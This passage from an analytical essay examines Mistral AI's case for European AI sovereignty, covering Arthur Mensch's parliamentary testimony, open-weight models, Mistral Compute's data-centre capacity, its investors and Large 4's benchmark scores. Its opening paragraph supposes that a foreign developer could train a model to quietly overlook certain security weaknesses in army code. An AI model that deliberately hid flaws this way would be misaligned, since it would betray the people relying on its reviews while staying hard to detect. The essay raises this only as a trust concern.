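If Mensch is right that everyone's models, including Chinese ones, find the same flaws, his argument for a French model has to rest on trust instead of ability. Trust is a good reason to care about a model's origin when the code protects a country. Running a freely downloadable Chinese model offline would keep the army's code secret, but the developer could have trained the model to overlook certain weaknesses, and the army would have trouble detecting this from the outside.

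The owner of a closed model also decides how it may be used, which is awkward when the customer is a government. Philippe Latombe, the chairman of the commission of inquiry, raised Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department over permitted uses. Mensch replied that Mistral has no legitimate authority to tell an army what it may do with the technology. He said Mistral explains how reliable its tools are, and the army, which has a democratic mandate, decides how to use them.

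This view of who should be in control is coherent, but also convenient for a company that sells to armies. It removes one possible check on misuse. Mensch had just told Latombe that Mistral's systems keep humans in the loop for important decisions, and had admitted that people think less as the machine does more. In the same answer, he called AI in autonomous systems indispensable. If the army alone decides how to use the product, Mistral cannot guarantee that a human stays in the loop.

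The argument also applies better to France than to the rest of Europe. Mistral works with France's allies too, and Mensch noted that export controls apply because the technology has both civilian and military uses. A foreign defence ministry that relied on Mistral would answer to its own voters for how it used the product, but it might need permission from officials in another country to receive it.

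### Open weights as a substitute

For most civilian uses, open-weight models already remove the danger that the June suspension exposed, because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy from abroad. Several companies can host the same model, so a customer can also change hosts and keep the same model.

The search engine Ecosia shows how easily some customers can switch AI providers. It left OpenAI in May 2026 and announced in a blog post, *Our AI just got even better*, that a European provider now ran almost all its AI. It wanted technology "not subject to political whims" and a possible route to hosting its own models. By October it had also left the new provider, Mistral. TechNode reports that Ecosia's chief executive, Christian Kroll, complained of disappointing quality and recurring technical problems, including overloaded servers.

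Kroll told Politico that switching to Chinese and other open models halved Ecosia's costs and improved quality and performance. His cost figure is one customer's estimate, and it doesn't separate the price of the models from the price of hosting them, so it is weak evidence that Chinese models cost half as much as French ones. The better evidence is that Ecosia changed supplier twice in about five months, which shows that a search engine can replace its model quickly. More customers may soon have that choice. Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, found that open models were gaining ground on cost, capability and adoption, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026).

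Open weights meet two of Mensch's three requirements better than the third. A state can adapt a downloaded model and keep it. Inspecting the model is harder, because engineers can test its behaviour but can't tell from the weights what data went into it. Mensch told the deputies that Mistral trains its own large models because this is indispensable for knowing what they contain and controlling them. That is a good reason for someone in Europe to train models, but Mistral's training doesn't give its customers the same knowledge. The European Open Source AI Index welcomed the Mistral 3 family in December 2025 as filling a gap for high-performance European models, but called it "lightweight on openness".

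Mensch objects that those who download a model have no say in the next release. This matters to a state because it will also need good models in the future, but how much it matters depends on how fast the old version loses its value. A search engine can summarise web pages with last year's model, and its users may barely notice. A team defending a power grid has to keep its model current because its attackers will use this year's. Mensch's objection is therefore strong in security and other contests between opponents, but fairly weak for routine office work.

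The objection also applies to Mistral. A company in Cologne, to use KIberblick's example, has no more say over Mistral's next release than over a Chinese developer's. KIberblick recommends that companies prepare to switch by writing software, prompts and tests that aren't tied to one supplier and choosing in advance a substitute they could run themselves. That is enough for a single company, as long as somebody keeps publishing good models.

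Europe as a whole can't take the supply of open models for granted. If the Chinese developers stopped publishing, or their government stopped them, every company that had prepared to switch models would have fewer options at the same time. A European laboratory that publishes its weights would insure against this, even if its models were some way behind the frontier. To offer much protection, it would have to publish promptly and under a licence that customers can rely on.

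### Language, ethics and information

Mensch also fears dependence on other people's values. He told the deputies that AI shapes a society's culture, language and ethics because it generates content. He said that models have "a certain politics" and that people increasingly receive information and take actions through them. Without a European alternative, Europeans would have to accept the choices and biases of American and Chinese developers.

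Some of those choices enter during training. In the first years of generative AI, developers relied heavily on human annotators, who indicated which answers they preferred. Mensch said that Mistral's annotators worked for suppliers in the United States and Europe, and that Mistral preferred Europe because it needed speakers of European languages. In 2023 and 2024, automatic feedback, such as running code to see whether it works, replaced much of this work. That kind of feedback can teach a model to program, but not what to say about immigration or abortion. A company's nationality is therefore a poor guide to its model's values, because a French laboratory's model can absorb American preferences from annotators and probably also from its training text.

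The Institute of the Estonian Language recently tested how well 60 models recognise or reject manipulative content associated with Russian propaganda. Miller (2026) reports in *Mistral's Struggles Highlight Challenges in Generative AI and Investor Confidence* that all four of Mistral's models finished in the bottom third. The best came 47th, and none had a success rate above 40%. For a country on Russia's border, these results matter more than where Mistral is based.

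The Estonian ranking shows that Mistral's models differ from many others, but not that they have a more European outlook. The difference may be partly due to how openly developers supply their models. Il Sole 24 Ore points out that closed systems come with editorial choices and political filters, which open models deliberately leave to the user or the client. An Estonian ministry, for example, could add its own filter to an open model rather than accept the one a closed model's owner had chosen.

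The test does not show whether American models spread American values, and Mensch's argument depends on their doing so. Researchers would have to put the same contested questions to French, American and Chinese models in several languages. To support Mensch, the answers would have to differ by the developer's country even when the language stayed the same. A difference only between Chinese and Western models would not be enough, because Europeans could then avoid the problem by buying American.

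Mensch weakened the cultural argument himself by introducing it as a problem that does not directly concern Mistral, because the company has no significant consumer business. Mistral could meet all its commercial targets without changing what most Europeans read from a chatbot. If the danger is cultural, Europe needs a popular consumer assistant more than another supplier to banks and ministries.

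He also said that Mistral wants its models to follow instructions and have as little bias as possible, though he did not claim to have fully solved the problem. If a developer could remove all bias, an American one could too, and a model's origin would no longer matter for culture. If some bias always remains, somebody has to choose which, and Mensch can reasonably say that Europeans should be able to make that choice, but this supports models that users can modify, whoever trained them.

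Mensch's argument about software fits Mistral's own business. He pointed out that models that write code choose between code libraries, the ready-made components programmers build with, and that some choices are more secure than others. A coding assistant that usually picks one company's database or cloud service would also steer customers towards that company, often without anyone noticing. European firms could adopt American products this way even if the assistant had no political bias.

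## Mistral Compute, the French state and ASML

Mensch's plan requires a European company that runs its own models on machines it controls. Mistral set out to become one on 11 June 2025, when it announced Mistral Compute, a service that rents out computing capacity. The offer ranged from bare servers with Nvidia processors to a fully managed platform, and included the software Mistral uses to train its own models (Mistral, 2025). Mistral presented the service as an alternative to American and Chinese clouds. Its ten launch partners included BNP Paribas, Thales and the railway company SNCF.

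Mistral promised "tens of thousands of GPUs" but named no site. NVIDIA (2025) announced the same day that the first phase would have 18,000 Grace Blackwell systems. An NVIDIA blog post instead said 18,000 GPUs, which is the more useful figure because one system can contain several GPUs. The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure* places the chips in Essonne, south of Paris.

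Four months earlier, the cloud company Fluidstack had announced a training cluster for Mistral at Bruyères-le-Châtel, also in Essonne, with room for more than 18,000 GPUs. The location and GPU count match those of Mistral Compute, which suggests that Mistral Compute began largely as a second use for a cluster Mistral had already ordered.

Several companies share the site. Eclairion, a French specialist in modular data centres, owns the building, and Fluidstack, which began at Oxford University, delivers the cluster. DatacenterDynamics reports that the investment firm Tikehau Capital has put €160 million into Eclairion. Data Center Map's *Eclairion Bruyères-le-Châtel* lists Mistral as a tenant. Mistral told customers that they could "own it top to bottom", but it does not fully own its own first site.

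### Working and promised capacity

By June 2026, according to NVIDIA, the first deployment was running with 18,000 GB200 systems, and Mistral was building a 44-megawatt data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Linklaters, the law firm that advised seven banks on an $830 million loan for GPUs at the same site, gives a different count of 13,800 of the newer GB300s. These would bring Mistral's total powered capacity to 44 megawatts in the second quarter of 2026.

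Mensch told the deputies that a GPU needs about 2 kilowatts. At that rate, 44 megawatts is enough for roughly 22,000 GPUs, but the two counts add up to 31,800, which would need about 64 megawatts. Either the counts overlap or some of the chips are elsewhere.

| Site or goal | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel | 44 MW | First chips working by June 2026; full capacity due the same quarter |
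| Sweden | 25 MW | Mensch spoke of it as existing in May 2026 |
| Another French site | 80 MW | Planned for 2027 |
| All sites together | 200 MW | Goal for the end of 2027 |
| All sites together | 1,000 MW | Goal for 2029 |

The Swedish cluster may not have been running when Mensch mentioned it, because Linklaters' total of 44 megawatts is too low to include it. Best Practice AI's *What is the recent moves by Mistral to raise finance?* dates Mistral's €1.2 billion lease with the Swedish operator EcoDataCenter to February 2026, three months before the hearing.

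Even if all the named sites open on time, their combined capacity will be 149 megawatts, a quarter short of the 2027 goal. Mistral would then have to expand fivefold in two years to reach a gigawatt. At Mensch's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, this would cost far more than Mistral has raised, and the 50% margin he counts on depends on reaching that size.

The bank loan shows how he might pay for it. It is a "limited recourse" loan, so the lenders rely mainly on the project's own income and equipment for repayment and have only a limited claim on the rest of the company. Linklaters calls it the first such financing of GPUs in Europe. The loan comes to about $60,000 per GPU. Banks will make more such loans only if customers sign long contracts, which is why Mensch keeps asking for public orders.

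### Campus IA

Mistral has little say in the largest project linked to it, Campus IA, a planned 1.4-gigawatt data-centre complex at Fouju, southeast of Paris. NVIDIA lists the partners as itself, Mistral, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. Arnaud Saint-Martin, the deputy whose constituency borders the site, put MGX's contribution at €35 billion. When he questioned Mensch in May 2026, the public inquiry was still under way and archaeologists were excavating the site.

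Mensch called Mistral's role in Campus IA "very minor". Mistral would rent one part of the campus, and the hyperscalers would use another. That is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's description of Mistral as a partner in establishing Europe's largest AI campus. So the campus's 1.4 gigawatts should not count towards Mistral's capacity, or towards Europe's leverage, until its developers disclose who has rented it.

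Asked about the Gulf money, Mensch said that sites of this size need investors who can spend tens of billions of euros, and that France has no pension funds able to do so. He conceded that foreign investors will want a profit. He considers their capital acceptable as long as control and governance are sound, and he cited Bpifrance's seat on the board as a safeguard. That seat can help protect the project from a bad decision, but it doesn't determine which customers get the chips.

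### The state as investor, lender and customer

Bpifrance has also invested in Mistral itself, joining the €1.7 billion round of September 2025, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025), and the €3 billion round a year later. Neither announcement gives its share. Bpifrance and La Banque Postale, another public institution, were also among the seven banks that provided the $830 million loan. NVIDIA lists Mistral among more than 150 start-ups that the state's Jean Zay supercomputer supports.

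Macron has helped publicize Mistral. In February 2025 he told television viewers to download Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, instead of ChatGPT, and that June he supplied a statement for NVIDIA's announcement. In November 2025 the French and German governments announced a plan with Mistral and the German software company SAP to bring European AI into public administration.

The French state is a less important customer than its publicity suggests. Mensch told the Assemblée nationale, from memory, that about 20% of Mistral's software revenue comes from public buyers, and about 10% from French public buyers. Even if the €1 billion in revenue he was aiming for all came from software, French public orders would be worth at most about €100 million a year. The clients include the armed forces ministry, the state's digital directorate and the employment agency, but he gave no sums. Luxembourg has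 gone further than France, with a framework contract for its central administration.

A government that invests in a company, lends to it and buys from it has reasons to keep buying even when a competitor's product is better. Luxembourg became a shareholder in September 2026, so it has the same conflict of interest. The orders may still be justified, but the conflict strengthens the case for open tenders and short commitments to any one model.

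### Microsoft and the AI Act

Mistral's critics in Brussels object to its closeness to governments for a different reason. In late 2023, as the EU was finishing its AI Act, Mensch argued publicly that the law should regulate products, not the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral, and France, Germany and Italy took a similar position in the negotiations. In February 2024, weeks after the member states had approved the text, Microsoft announced a multi-year partnership with Mistral and invested €15 million in the company.

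Some members of the European Parliament felt that they had made concessions to a European champion that was really working with an American giant. Mensch answered that Mistral had signed a reselling agreement and remained committed to open models. The €15 million investment bought very little of the company, which supports him on control. But legislators would have wanted to know about the talks before they voted, however small the investment. The episode also weakens his claim, at the hearing, that Americans win in Brussels because they have more lobbyists, since three governments backed Mistral in this case.

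Microsoft announced a new, much larger deal with Mistral on 21 July 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that Mistral will add thousands of Nvidia's latest Vera Rubin chips in Europe and that Microsoft will take no new shares. The lack of new shares matters because the EU had already looked into the relationship on competition grounds. The word "fund" is slightly misleading because Microsoft is a customer. According to the companies' joint statement, it will use part of Mistral's capacity for its own AI development and cloud services. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft strikes 'multi-billion dollar' deal for Mistral's AI computing power* notes that the companies disclosed neither the price nor the amount of power.

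Mensch can count this as leverage, since a hyperscaler is now paying a European company for something it needs. But a contract worth at least $2 billion is very large for Mistral, and Microsoft can demand a lot at renewal. The deal also uses some of Europe's spare electricity, the resource Mensch is most worried about, to provide computing for Microsoft. He had warned the deputies two months earlier that American companies would take that electricity. His best defence is that Mistral keeps the site, the grid connection and the margin, and can use the income to build more.

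### ASML and the €3 billion round

ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025. It received about 11% of the company and an advisory seat on Mistral's strategic committee, which went to ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen (ASML, 2025). The investment made ASML the main shareholder, according to École polytechnique (2025), where Mensch studied.

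ASML gave commercial reasons for its investment and did not cite European sovereignty, although many commentators treated the deal as a step towards it. The company's statement described using AI in its machines, research and operations to get better systems to customers sooner. Christophe Fouquet, its chief executive, expected benefits for customers and joint research, and Mensch spoke of technological progress across the chip and AI industries. Neither mentioned sovereignty. The idea that ASML wanted to reduce its dependence on American and Chinese models comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters, according to IO+'s *ASML invests $1.5 billion in European AI leader Mistral* (2025). It may be true, but the commercial reasons are enough to explain the deal.

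ASML's stake gives Mistral money, an important industrial client and a large European shareholder. But it doesn't bring Mistral closer to a supply of processors, because ASML sells its machines to chip factories and nothing in the agreement entitles Mistral to the processors those factories make.

A year later, Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of about €21 billion. Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that South Korea's Samsung Electronics, the investment firm PSG Equity and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund led the round together. Mistral's announcement, reproduced in StorageNewsletter's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier* (2026), lists Samsung first and the other two as co-leads.

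The full investor list in Pulse 2.0's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion Series D At More Than €21 Billion Valuation* is as international as Ecosia's complaint implied. It includes ASML, BNP Paribas and Bpifrance, but also BlackRock, Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Salesforce Ventures and Nvidia. Microsoft did not take part in the round.

At Mensch's price per gigawatt, Mistral could build about 70 megawatts and run them for five years with €3 billion, if it spent nothing on research. Anthropic's valuation is about 40 times Mistral's.

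### How close Large 4 comes to the frontier

Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026, meeting its own deadline. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which about 49 billion are active for each token, and it covers all the EU's official languages. According to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), Mistral trained it from scratch in Europe on 3,800 Nvidia GPUs.

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gave these scores on its general index at the end of October:

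| Model | Score | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 59 | Closed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 58 | Closed |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | Open weights, China |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | Open weights, China |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 30 | Open weights, China |
| Mistral Large 4 | 26 | Open weights, France |

Large 4 is therefore not a frontier model. Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's ML4* (2026) reports that Mistral made a more modest claim before the release, that it would be the strongest open-weight model outside China. The ranking is consistent with that claim.

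The model does better at programming. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project would accept the model's changes, it scored 19.7%, just ahead of the Chinese open models but far behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 46%. It also led the open models by 41% to 40% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. That lead looked likely to be brief, since KIberblick reported on 30 October that the Chinese company Moonshot planned to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 67%, by 4 November.

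In its announcement, Mistral also claims to lead open models in defensive security, but its own chart shows two Chinese models ahead. On a test of finding, reproducing and repairing software flaws, Large 4 scored 51%, compared with 57% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 56% for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The American defence consultancy Booz Allen did find that Large 4 detected flaws about as well as other leading models, which gives some support to what Mensch told the deputies about Mistral's ability to find them. Still, the test scores mean that an army that picks Mistral over the Chinese models because it trusts Mistral more would give up some ability.

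Mensch has forecast that Mistral will catch up within months. The best evidence for his forecast is that three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, raised the model's Terminal-Bench score by 13 points between the preview and the release. But improving on one kind of task is much easier than improving on all of them, and Mistral's competitors are improving too. A gap of more than 30 points on the general index makes his forecast look unrealistic.

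Some critics think Europe's shortage of people who can train the best models is worse than its shortage of chips. The Chinese results support this view, since Chinese laboratories have better open models than Mistral despite American restrictions on advanced processors. Training Large 4 also took only about a fifth as many GPUs as Mistral's first deployment contains. This evidence isn't conclusive, because researchers need spare chips for the many experiments before a final training run, and Mistral needs others to serve customers. Still, a company that doubled its capacity without improving its methods would mostly raise its costs.

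Large 4's licence is less open than the word "open" suggests. Mistral released its predecessor, Large 3, under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone sell access to a model (Mistral, 2025). Large 4 has Mistral's own licence, which lets companies use and modify the model and build it into their products for free, but anyone whose business is hosting models for others needs a separate agreement with Mistral for any commercial use. Moonshot requires such an agreement for Kimi K3 only from hosts with more than $20 million in group revenue.

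Few customers can run Large 4 themselves, because the standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs. Most will rent it from a host, and Mistral now decides which companies can host it. European cloud companies also need its permission. Mensch warned that a foreign developer could tighten the licence with its next release, and Mistral has just tightened its own.

Mistral has also cut the price of Large 4 by about half since the preview, to $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. This helps customers but hurts a plan that relies on high margins. On the Artificial Analysis tasks, Large 4 still costs more than three times as much as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scores higher.

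### Where Washington could still stop Mistral

Mensch's test is whether a company has enough of its own to bargain with. The answer is different at each link in the chain.

| Link | What Mistral has gained | What others could still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Working GPUs in France, which nobody can recall | Washington: new exports. Nvidia: price and place in the queue |
| Cloud | Its own clusters and platform | Microsoft: a large contract and a sales channel |
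| Capital | Large European shareholders and public lenders | American funds: later investment |
| Models | Weights and training methods of its own | Nobody, for existing versions; chip suppliers, for larger ones |
| Customers | Most of its revenue comes from Europe | American clients: their share of revenue |

Mistral is weakest in chips. Nvidia is its supplier, its shareholder and its partner at Campus IA. At launch, the Mistral Nemotron model was available only through Nvidia's software platform. Foxconn and Bull plan to build Vera Rubin systems in the Czech Republic and France, which would bring some assembly work to Europe, but the processors would still be Nvidia's. If Washington restricted exports to Europe as it does to China, Mistral could keep serving customers with the chips it has, but it could not reach a gigawatt of computing capacity.

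Mistral's position in models is much stronger. No American order could withdraw Large 4 from a French server, and Mistral can train a successor on the machines it already runs. Models are the one link in the chain where the company almost completely meets Mensch's standard, although Large 4's quality limits the value of that independence.

Mistral's customer base is harder to judge because the figures conflict. Mensch said in May that 75% of revenue came from Europe, but Nolan reported in August that about 40% came from outside it. If Nolan is right, Mistral has more exports to bargain with, but more of its income is also exposed to American decisions. Mistral's finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, told Reuters that it has just over 125 customers, so losing a few large ones would hurt its revenue.

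Cyrielle Chatelain, the commission's rapporteur, asked Mensch whether Americans could buy Mistral. He replied that American venture funds held less than 30% of it, and that he would gladly have taken European money if there had been any. He admitted that part of the profit therefore goes to the United States, but said some of it returns because those funds also raise money in Europe. He said that a company that sells itself has in some way failed, and that Mistral turns down offers to buy it and wants to list on a stock exchange eventually.

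These are statements of intent, which can change when money runs short. In September, Bergqvist said that Mistral was not in talks about a listing. The French government can block foreign takeovers in sensitive technologies, which is probably a firmer guarantee than the founders' wishes. But the government can't make anyone finance the next data centre, and a company that needs tens of billions of dollars for a gigawatt of computing capacity will have to keep seeking money from foreign investors and customers.
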